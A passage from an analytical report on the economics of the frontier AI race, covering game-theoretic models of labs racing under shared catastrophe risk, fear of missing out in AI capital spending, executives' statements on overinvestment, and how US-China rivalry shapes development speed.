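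That describes an assurance game, but the remarks fit a prisoner's dilemma just as well, because in both games the firms prefer slowing together to racing together. The games differ in whether a lab would keep to a slowdown if its rivals did. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. He may have thought that rivals would cheat whatever his own company did, or only that nobody could check whether they were complying.

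### Gan's calculation: 18 months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify a race between three labs. The model covers a future "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan does not try to explain the years since 2022.

Each lab splits its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Safety always gets 5%, and each lab picks one share for research on stronger models and keeps it throughout. More of this research shortens the takeoff, but with diminishing returns. The takeoff lasts 22.1 months if the labs put 25% of their computing power into it and 18 months if they put in 50%.

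The labs also share the risk of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, which would destroy the future profits of all three no matter which lab caused it. This risk rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge builds up. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens the exposure to danger. In the baseline, the first effect is larger, so delay makes the takeoff safer. A lab that speeds up puts the other two labs' equally large future profits at risk along with its own, but it considers only its own when deciding how fast to go.

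The labs compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. A one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough hazard. With N labs, a monthly discount rate of r, a contest strength of κ and a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, a racing lab's threshold is

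N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

With Gan's values, the threshold is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, it is only r, or 0.25%, because the labs count the whole hazard and none can gain a head start.

| Case | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Head starts no longer help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
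| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff, and the paper reports the other figures. Giving research only 0.06% of computing power nearly halts it. If the common rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best share of computing power for research is 7.7%, and the takeoff lasts 30 months with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

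A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest between labs first achieves 63 of those points, or 91% of the reduction. But if each lab already counts all the hazard it adds, removing the contest only lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the reduction. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so neither share is uniquely correct. Gan reports both, along with their average of 65%.

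These shares refer to risk. For speed, measured in months, the contest accounts for about 72% of the difference between racing and a common rule if it is removed first, and about 63% if it is removed second. The order therefore matters much less for speed than for risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's share of the risk gap falls to 69% or 20%, depending on the order, and its share of the difference in months falls to about 49% or 38%.

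### What the contest's share includes

The inputs are scenario assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the size of the prize and the growth of computing power. The paper describes its numbers as illustrative, not as estimates for any actual lab.

Gan's treatment of the contest's strength is a bigger problem for explaining why development is fast. He assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research and chooses the contest strength that makes this their best choice, rather than measuring how much a head start helps a lab win customers. At that research share, a month of delay removes 8.3% of the hazard. Discounting and the uncounted hazard explain why a lab would turn down a month of delay that removes up to 0.75%, and in the model, the contest accounts for the remaining 7.5%.

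That 7.5% would also include the effect of any other reason for going fast. Suppose head starts don't help at all, but the labs' leaders are eager to reach advanced AI because they think it will cure diseases or want to see it in their lifetimes. If that eagerness makes them count each month of delay as a further 2.5% loss, their threshold is 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. They choose the same 50% research share and finish in the same 18 months, so an observer who sees only their speed can't tell the two cases apart.

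A common rule would stretch the takeoff to about 37 months if the labs were eager to go fast anyway, but to 69 months if only the contest were driving them. The headline comparison of 18 months with 69 therefore assumes that labs have no such eagerness.

The labs' beliefs about danger matter just as much. If they think a full-speed takeoff has less than about an 11.8% chance of ending in catastrophe, they would devote at least half of their computing power to research even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5% to 10%, though not for a full-speed takeoff specifically. If the people running the labs hold similar views about the takeoff, the model can explain the assumed speed without a contest.

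Some omissions have the opposite effect. The labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers during the takeoff, but a real lab gives up revenue when it moves chips to research, which gives it a reason to do less research. Something else, perhaps the contest, would therefore have to be stronger to keep the share at 50%.

### One lab's restraint

If only one lab in the model cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formula, they then finish in about 20 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop 27% as large as a common rule would achieve. A voluntary promise by all three labs to keep to the common rule's pace would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit speed, so in this model the race stays as fast as before.

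More competitors make the race faster. Two labs would take 27.7 months and four would take 14.6, although in this comparison each new lab brings its own computing power. Each added lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from, and every lab then takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it adds. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could gain a head start, each would bear the full hazard of its own research, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there were. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

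### Waiting for a rival to go first

Rivalry doesn't always make firms go faster. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) examines how two firms time the release of a product that may turn out to be unsafe. Each firm can release it now, or test it for one period and then decide. Releasing an unsafe product costs the firm money but reveals that it is unsafe. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later.

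Suppose there is a 55% chance that the product is unsafe, a failure costs as much as a safe product earns in one period, and tests always find the problem. The two firms use such similar technology that either both products are safe or neither is. A lone firm would test first. With these values, the formulas of Choi and colleagues give three results for two firms:

- If the first firm keeps 80% of the market, releasing early pays whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
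- If it keeps 70%, each firm does best to copy the other, as in an assurance game.
- If it keeps 60%, both firms wait.

Choi and colleagues attribute early release in the 70% case to fear of missing out. Under this report's definitions, it is competitive pressure, because releasing early is a sound response when a rival releases early.

Now suppose that tests catch only 75% of unsafe products, the product has a 60% chance of being unsafe, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. If a safe product earns a lone firm 1 per period, each firm expects 0.10 if both release early. But a firm that waits while its rival releases expects 0.16, because it learns whether the product is safe without risking a loss. Each firm does better by waiting whatever its rival does, so they end up in a prisoner's dilemma where both go slowly and expect only 0.07 each.

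A lone firm would also wait in this case, so the two rivals are slower than partners who share their profits, but no slower than a firm on its own. The model covers only the release of finished products, and a lab could keep researching at full speed while it waited to release. A lab might also wait in research, letting a rival find out at the rival's expense whether an approach works, though Choi and colleagues don't model that.

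### How rivals can hold each other back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a regulator. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and each firm can develop faster or slower than that. There is no danger until the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle, at which point the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits.

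The firms race when the hazard is low. When it is high, racing forever isn't stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, both racing and keeping pace with safety are stable. In one of the paper's examples from this middle range, two firms that are level with each other and keep pace with safety each earn about 16% more than they would by racing. But a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

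The firms can hold to the slower pace because each expects the other to race forever if it speeds up. A lone firm has no rival to restrain it this way. Whether two rivals would be slower than a lone firm depends on how much of each firm's profit growth comes from taking the other's customers (business stealing). In the example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the hazard were constant, a lone firm whose profits also grew at a rate of 2 would race, while the two rivals might not. If half of that growth came from business stealing, a lone firm's profits would grow at a rate of only 1, so it would keep pace with safety, while the two rivals might race.

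Cooperation also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. If a firm can develop a model in secret before releasing it, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, a long enough delay can make the slower pace unsustainable. This is a real obstacle because frontier labs do keep unreleased models. Independent evaluators inside the labs could reduce it by reporting progress earlier.

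In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop development only permanently. All development happens at the same speed, so rivalry changes how far the firms go. With the values used in one of the paper's charts, they stop after about 1.0 units of time if they always share the market equally, and after as many as 3.5 if being ahead wins market share. They still stop because each can see when the other stops and knows that its rival will stop if it does. But they may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that its rival would never stop.

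### What the theory can establish

Rivalry can make labs that care only about profit develop AI much faster than they would under a common rule, even when all of them would prefer the rule. This can happen without irrationality or unusual ambition, so a lab's participation in the race doesn't prove that it secretly wants the race.

These models aren't evidence that rivalry causes the present speed. Gan's figure of 18 months isn't either, because he assumed that speed and then worked out how strong the contest would have to be to produce it. The models produce restraint if a lead is worth less, if rivals can observe each other sooner, or if firms believe the danger is greater, and nobody has measured these conditions well for the frontier labs. The models also assume that firms work out their best response correctly, which laboratory experiments on racing can test.

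## What is fear of missing out, and how does it differ from a sound response to rivals?

A firm that fears missing out misjudges how best to respond to its rivals and goes too fast. Psychologists use the term for the feeling rather than the mistake. In 2013, Andrew Przybylski and colleagues published a questionnaire that measures how much people worry that others are having rewarding experiences without them. Fear doesn't always lead to a mistake, since someone terrified of fire still makes a sensible purchase by buying a smoke alarm. A calm executive can also make the mistake by copying a rival's bad investment.

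### Where a sound response ends

Suppose a firm has to decide whether to build a data centre before it knows whether customers will come. In this made-up example, building earns 100 if they come and loses 50 if they don't. If the firm has no rivals, waiting earns 60 if the customers come, because the firm can still serve them later, and nothing if they don't. If it has rivals, waiting loses 100 if the customers come, because the rivals win them and take some of the firm's existing business too.

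| Choice | Customers come | They don't | Expected value at a 10% chance | At 30% | At 60% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Build | 100 | −50 | −35 | −5 | 40 |
| Wait, no rivals | 60 | 0 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| Wait, with rivals | −100 | 0 | −10 | −30 | −60 |

A firm with no rivals should build a data centre if it puts the chance of a market above about 56%, but with rivals the threshold falls to 20%. If the firm puts the chance at 60%, the profit motive is enough to explain building. At 30%, competitive pressure is needed to explain it. At 10%, neither explains it, and a firm that builds anyway because others are building is showing fear of missing out.

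At 30%, the firm expects to lose 5 by building but 30 by waiting, so building is sensible despite the expected loss. An outsider would need to know what chance the firm had in mind to tell these cases apart, and the executives may never have written a number down.

### When the others may know something

Other firms' decisions are also evidence about whether a market will develop. Suppose the chance that it will is 50% before any trial, and each firm can run a trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. A firm invests if it thinks the market is more likely than not to develop, and follows its own trial when the evidence is evenly balanced.

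The first two firms' trials go well, so both invest. The third firm's trial goes badly. It can't see the others' results, but it can infer from their decisions that both were good. One of those good results cancels its own bad one, which leaves one good result and a 70% chance of success. In odds, the calculation is 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3. The third firm therefore invests despite its own bad result.

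The third firm would have invested whatever its trial had found, so a fourth firm learns nothing from watching it. The fourth firm and every later one are therefore in the same position as the third. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch named this an information cascade in 1992. If no market is coming, there is about a 16% chance that the firms will still end up in a cascade of investment. A hundred firms could then invest because of two misleading trials, even though pooling all hundred results would almost certainly have shown them that no market was coming.

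Each firm and each manager in a cascade responds correctly to the evidence they have, even though the group may waste a fortune. This isn't fear of missing out, although it looks the same from outside.

Cascades break easily because they rest on so little information. If a later firm runs a trial that is 90% accurate and gets a bad result, it will estimate a 38% chance of success and stay out. The hyperscalers have similarly strong evidence in their own orders and revenue, so a cascade is a weaker explanation of their spending in 2026 than it would have been in 2023. A cascade might better explain what investors do, since they see the spending before the returns.

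In the summer of 2026, an index of chipmakers' shares fell 11% in two days after Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a business to rent out its computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?* Investors may have been treating Meta's purchases as proof of demand. A simpler explanation, though, is that chipmakers earn less if a large customer turns out to have chips to spare.

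### Failing in company

A manager may also follow the crowd to protect a reputation. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein assume that able managers tend to reach similar judgements because they notice the same things, while poor managers make different mistakes. A manager who is wrong alone therefore looks like a poor one.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all managers are able. The able ones all reach the same judgement, which is right 80% of the time, and each of the others guesses and is right half the time. Observers see the decisions of two managers and how things turned out, and they assume that both followed their own judgement. They should then put the chance that one of them is able at:

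| This manager's decision was | The other manager did the same | The other did the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

Agreeing with the other manager helps a manager's reputation whether the decision turns out well or badly. Suppose a rival has already chosen to build, and this manager thinks there is a 15% chance that the customers will come. Building gives him an expected reputation of 49%, and waiting gives him 47%, so he builds. But with the payoffs in the data centre example, his firm should wait, because building is only worthwhile when that chance is at least 20%. His choice is rational for him but bad for the firm. Whether it counts as fear of missing out depends on whether we judge it by his interests or the firm's.

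*The gunslinger's dilemma* (Buntz, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI spending. A chief executive who overspends can say he followed the industry consensus, while one who holds back and turns out to be wrong has no such excuse. Buntz argues this but has no data on what executives fear.

The argument fits a hired chief executive better than it fits Mark Zuckerberg, who is protected from dismissal because he controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes. If executives were spending mainly out of fear for their jobs, Meta should be the company most willing to hold back. But Hindustan Times describes Meta as the most ambitious of the four big spenders and reports that the company expected to put well over half of its 2026 revenue into capital investment. Zuckerberg may still care what people think of him, but career risk doesn't seem necessary to sustain the spending.

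### Overrating one's own chances

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested a different mistake in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Participants chose simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a set number of firms. Entrants who ranked high enough to fit shared $50, and the rest lost $10 each. If there was room for four and nine people entered, the five losers together lost $50, the same amount the four winners gained.

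Luck decided the ranking in some rounds, and skill at puzzles or trivia decided it in others. More people entered when skill counted. The effect was strongest when people knew before signing up for the experiment that skill would matter, because this attracted those who thought they were good at puzzles or trivia. They seemed to forget that everyone else in the room had signed up for the same reason.

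Camerer and Lovallo also asked participants to predict how many others would enter the market, and the predictions were fairly good. Participants who entered crowded markets knew roughly how many competitors they would face, but underestimated how good those competitors were.

Frontier labs could make the same mistake, since people who start or join one presumably think they have a good chance of winning. If four companies each build enough capacity to serve 40% of a market, together they have built 160% of what it needs, even if each knows exactly who its rivals are. The error is bad for the firm but can be good for the founder, at least for a while, because confidence helps in raising money.

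Overconfidence differs from imitation because a lab that overrates itself might have entered the race even if nobody else had. But a crowded market should make a firm more cautious, and overconfidence weakens that caution, so an overconfident firm can follow its rivals further than it otherwise would.

### Fear of regret

In the data centre example, if there is a 10% chance that customers will come, the firm does better to wait, even if it has rivals. The expected value is −10 for waiting and −35 for building.

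Now suppose its chief executive mainly wants to avoid regret, meaning the gap between what the firm got and what it could have got by choosing differently. If he builds and no customers come, the firm has lost 50 and could have lost nothing, so the regret is 50. If he waits and the customers come, it has lost 100 and could have gained 100, so the regret is 200. He should build, because that minimizes the worst possible regret.

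This rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, does not use probabilities. If he followed it, he would build even if the chance of a market were 1%. Using the rule is defensible when nobody can estimate the chances, and some AI executives may feel they are in that position. But if the chance is 10%, following the rule costs the firm 25 on average.

The rule favours haste here because there are rivals. Without them, a firm that waited would still earn 60 if the customers came. Its worst regret from waiting would then be 40, less than the 50 it risks by building, so the same chief executive would wait. Of the four mechanisms, this one comes closest to the everyday meaning of fear of missing out, because others' activity triggers it and it pushes the firm beyond what its evidence supports.

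Investing out of fear of missing out may still be rational for a chief executive who expects to be remembered for missing the biggest technology of his lifetime. He could reasonably pay a good deal to avoid that, but shareholders pay most of the bill for these investments.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play an online race in which each participant ran a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

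Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 points for each round. But the winner, unlike the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose it in half the rounds with a 60% maximum faced a 30% risk.

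Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. The analysis of 338 participants and 2,888 decisions supported neither prediction. Participants in both groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time.

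The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the regressions that account for participants' backgrounds and earlier events in the race. The groups also weren't well matched, since South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

The results that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after they saw that their predictions had failed. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had just done so. The coefficient of 0.607 (p = 0.002) means the odds were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing that option to about 65%. In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, the coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057).

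The evidence on race position is weaker, and the title "Falling behind drives unsafe development" seems to overstate it. Participants who were further ahead chose the unsafe option less often, with a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048) after adjusting for their first choice in the race. Without that adjustment, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113), which isn't statistically significant. Both figures apply only when both players had just played safe. For someone who had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe opponent, the paper's coefficients add up to about +0.17, so being further ahead went with slightly more unsafe play, if anything.

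Fernández Domingos and Han interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but they didn't measure fear. They asked participants to explain their choices in a survey at the end, but don't analyse the answers in the paper. Copying an opponent might also be reciprocity, which is common in experiments on repeated games that don't involve a race.

Choosing the unsafe option could also be sound strategy, and a participant with no fear at all would have chosen it in two situations. The first was facing an opponent who always chose it. With a 60% maximum risk, a participant would then earn 27.2 points on average by always choosing it too, and only 5.4 by always playing safe. The second was being too far behind to win. Such a participant had nothing to lose, because only winners could suffer a setback and the unsafe option earned more in every round.

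With a 90% maximum, catching up could be a mistake. Against an opponent who always chose the unsafe option, a participant who also always chose it would tie and earn 6.8 points on average. A participant who played safe in the first round and then copied the opponent would stay half a step behind, never face the setback and earn about 16.6 points. Rushing to draw level would lose that advantage. A better test for fear of missing out would compare each choice with the best one available at that moment and check whether people went too fast more often than too slowly.

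Even then, some of the excess might come from bad arithmetic. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game and found that a model could recall the rules well but still calculate expected payoffs poorly. The human participants had to pass a comprehension test, but they may still have been unable to calculate the payoffs. They also all had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much having one speeds people up.

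### Is underspending really the greater risk?

Executives have defended their spending with an argument that sounds a lot like fear of missing out. An analyst on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) asked whether the industry was about to build too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us". He said that if Alphabet built too much, the equipment would last a long time and the company could use it elsewhere.

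Zuckerberg made a similar case on a podcast in September 2025. He said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the higher risk. He said a company that expected superintelligence in five years would be out of position if it arrived in three (Fortune, 2025). He also called it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble (Molla, *Zuckerberg*).

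Those two remarks are consistent. In the data centre example, a firm with rivals should build even if it thinks there is a 75% chance that the customers won't come. The case for building early depends on the payoffs really being that lopsided, and Zuckerberg didn't put a figure on the benefit of being ready early. Suppose that building early wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late. If there is a 50% chance that it comes early, being ready has to be worth more than $200 billion to Meta to justify building early. If the chance is 10%, it has to be worth more than $1.8 trillion.

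On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said Meta was building computing capacity early to be ready for "the most optimistic cases". He said that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power in its main business, which could profitably use much more than it had. In the worst case, Meta would build more slowly for a while, until it needed all the capacity it already had.

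Zuckerberg described another fallback at Meta's shareholder meeting in May 2026. He said companies approached Meta almost every week, some of them asking to buy computing power for more than Meta had paid for it. Meta had so far turned them down because it had a use for the capacity, he said, but it could sell the capacity if it overbuilt, and that option was "partially what gives us confidence" in building (Phillips, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg Just Revealed Meta’s “Break In Case of Emergency” AI Plan*).

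A fallback like this can turn what looked like fear of missing out into a sound response to rivals. Suppose the firm in the example could rent out its unwanted data centre and lose 20 instead of 50. At a 10% chance that its own customers come, building now has an expected value of −8, slightly better than −10 for waiting.

Renting out surplus computing power works best when demand for AI is high, which is when Meta is least likely to need the fallback. Companies were offering Meta a premium in May 2026 because computing power was scarce. If demand for AI disappoints, the other hyperscalers will have spare capacity at the same time, and rents will fall. Using the surplus in Meta's advertising business is a better hedge, because that business doesn't depend on selling AI. But the value of each additional chip there must fall at some point, and Zuckerberg didn't say at what point.

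Hindustan Times argues that renting out capacity would effectively confirm that Meta had overbuilt. It might, but a company that can rent out scarce equipment at a profit has a reason to do so even if it bought the right amount. According to the same article, most analysts doubted that Meta would cut back, though one thought its AI lab could conceivably have narrowed its ambitions.

Pichai's argument has held up well so far, at least for Alphabet. Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 103% higher than a year earlier, according to Business Standard. That success doesn't show that he estimated the odds correctly in 2024. Alphabet was then spending about $13 billion a quarter on capex, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending about four times as much. The claim that spending too little is worse than spending too much can support either figure, and a company that is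 right about this can still overspend, because the claim doesn't specify when further spending stops being worthwhile.

These statements therefore fit both fear of missing out and a sound response to rivals. Pichai spoke of being "at the front" and Zuckerberg of being "out of position", so both were thinking about their rivals as well as the return a company would earn without any. An executive responding sensibly to rivals would say the same things, and one who was simply afraid would have good reason to describe his fear to shareholders as a calculation.

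### Customers who fear falling behind

Business customers have been more open about their fear of missing out. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood what value these would bring. Respondents said only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return.

That is close to an admission of fear of missing out, but the question covered "some technologies", not only AI. Buying a technology before its value is clear can also be a cheap experiment, since a company that spends 0.1% of its revenue on a trial risks little and may learn a lot. IBM sells AI software and advice, so it benefits if executives believe their competitors are hurrying. Reporting a low success rate is less obviously good for its sales, although a consultancy can also make money by rescuing failing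 projects.

Dataiku, another company that sells AI software, published a poll of about 500 chief executives in 2025. Of those polled, 74% said they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to produce measurable gains from AI. This supports the idea that career risk matters, but the risk differs somewhat from the one in Scharfstein and Stein's model, because chief executives who have to show measurable gains can't protect themselves just by buying what everyone else buys.

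Neither survey is evidence of what motivates the people who run frontier labs or hyperscalers. Their companies earn revenue when customers buy AI out of fear. If a bank buys AI because it is afraid of falling behind, the cloud company that builds a data centre to serve the bank is responding to a real order, and the profit motive is enough to explain its decision. The cloud company's risk is that the bank will lose interest once it has checked the results.

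The way customers pay gives some idea of how large that risk is. A company can buy a year's licences in a panic and leave them unused, and the seller's revenue won't fall until the licences come up for renewal. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, so its revenue falls soon after they stop using its models. Fear alone can't easily sustain such sales for long, unless managers also press their staff to use AI so that the company appears to be keeping up.

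## Does rivalry between the United States and China drive the speed, or justify it?

Many people in the AI industry and the US government say that American labs have to hurry because China would otherwise take the lead. In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The same month, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs needed to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

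A belief about China can justify haste without causing it, since a lab might go just as fast if China had no AI industry. Whether it does justify haste depends partly on how much haste lowers the chance that China takes the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going at full speed raises the chance of a serious AI accident from 5% to 15% and lowers the chance of a Chinese lead from 30% to 10%. Full speed is then worth the risk if a Chinese lead would be more than half as bad as the accident. If full speed lowers China's chance only from 15% to 10%, a Chinese lead would have to be more than twice as bad as the accident. Two people with the same opinion of China's government can therefore disagree about the right speed because they estimate these chances differently.

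The argument also supports staying ahead, which may not require developing AI as fast as possible. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of such a lead.

### How the rivalry could speed up development

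Public money is the most obvious way the rivalry could speed up AI development, but so far the sums are small. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Together, the contracts are worth at most about 0.1% of the four big hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026. Military demand may grow, but it can't explain the spending to date.

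Permits and energy matter more, because supplies of power and equipment limit how fast companies can build. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the president signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. Faster permits can speed up development even if labs are no more eager to hurry. But states and local authorities control many permits, so the federal government can remove only some of the delay.

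Fear of China may have its largest effect by keeping rules from passing. If it stops Congress from imposing a common rule on American labs, it accounts for the difference in Gan's model between 18 months, when labs race, and 69 months, when they follow the rule. That is close to an upper limit, because Congress might have rejected the rule anyway, and a purely American rule would probably be looser than the one in the model.

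Fear of China may also lead staff to accept a pace they would otherwise resist. A researcher who thinks her lab is moving too fast may stay if she believes a Chinese lab would do the same work with less care. This could matter a good deal because good researchers are scarce, but it is hard to measure from outside the labs.

For any one lab, the closest rivals are usually American. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's model gives a rough idea of what this implies. With its values for head starts, a Chinese lab nine months behind would have about half the odds of each of three American labs that are level with one another. A month's delay would then cost an American lab this much of its expected share of the commercial prize:

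| Who delays by a month | Loss to each lab that delays |
| --- | --- |
| One American lab, if there is no Chinese lab | 4.9% |
| One American lab, if there is a Chinese lab | 5.3% |
| All three American labs, if there is a Chinese lab | 1.1% |

On these assumptions, China adds little to the pressure on a single lab. It matters more when the American labs consider slowing down together, because the Chinese lab is then the only one that gains. Even then, each lab would lose only about a fifth as much as it would by slowing alone. The table covers only commercial losses, and a government that sees a Chinese lead as a military threat has more to lose.

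### The race as a lobbying argument

Some critics think firms invoke China mainly to win favourable policies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has argued this since at least 2023, and writers at the online magazine Tech Policy Press have argued similarly. They say talk of an arms race helps companies resist regulation and makes their commercial interests look like the national interest.

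Firms' requests to the White House in early 2025, when it invited suggestions for its AI plan, give the critics some support. OpenAI asked for federal protection from state AI laws and the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and warned that Chinese developers would otherwise have an advantage. Google made similar requests and complained that export controls could burden American cloud companies. Anthropic asked for stricter controls on chip exports, government testing of models for security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The chipmaker Nvidia has argued for years that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

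Anthropic and Nvidia cited competition with China in support of opposite policies on chips, and each policy suited its proposer. Nvidia wants customers, while Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. OpenAI's request on copyright is probably the critics' best example, since free use of copyrighted work would save the company money even without Chinese competition.

A self-interested argument can still be correct and sincere, so a more useful test is whether firms act on it against their commercial interests. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, at least a few percent of Anthropic's revenue that year. In his November essay, Amodei also combined the warning about authoritarian states with calls for mandatory testing and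 for blocking the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would have no reason to do that if the warning were only a way to avoid regulation, though he might still favour rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its rivals can.

### Can talk of a race start one?

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if there isn't one. Such talk can discourage cooperation, make it seem that there is no time for precautions, and start a real race.

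The assurance game shows how this can happen. In the earlier example, with a 10% risk of disaster, each side should slow down if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Suppose each side starts out thinking the other is 60% likely to slow down, and then a series of speeches about Chinese ambitions lowers the American estimate to 40%. The Americans race, and the Chinese see this and race too, which makes the speeches appear to have been accurate.

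Something similar happened with weapons. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States was in fact ahead, but it then built many more missiles, and so did the Soviet Union.

Chips are the clearest case in AI, although actions probably mattered more than words there. In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which gave China a stronger reason to make its own. But China had already adopted a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it had wanted its own chip industry even earlier. American talk and policy may have intensified the rivalry, but they weren't its only cause.

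### Selling chips to a rival

The United States lets China buy some advanced chips, the most important input to AI. A government that saw AI purely as a security race would presumably refuse to sell them. According to AsiaOne, Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. President Trump has suggested that sales of the newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

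Selling older chips to a rival can be consistent with a security race if it weakens the rival's own chip industry. That doesn't seem to be working very well, since Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200 as it tried to develop its own chips. He also thought Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind".

The government has tightened other restrictions. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Congress plans to add more oversight of chip licences to the annual defence bill, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*. Trump, however, had put off tougher limits. When reporters asked him about divisions in his administration, he said he didn't want to insult China just before visiting it.

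This looks like a rivalry in which security competes with trade and chipmakers' profits. That makes it harder to believe that the pace of AI development follows from a consistent national security strategy. It doesn't show that the labs are insincere about China, because they don't set export policy.

### What China is trying to build

China's main policy documents focus more on using AI throughout the economy than on building AGI. The 2017 plan set targets for the size of the AI industry. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. An official at China's industry ministry has since said that over 30% of large manufacturers use AI, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. The same official also promised support for advanced chips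 and for more speculative research, such as AI inspired by the human brain.

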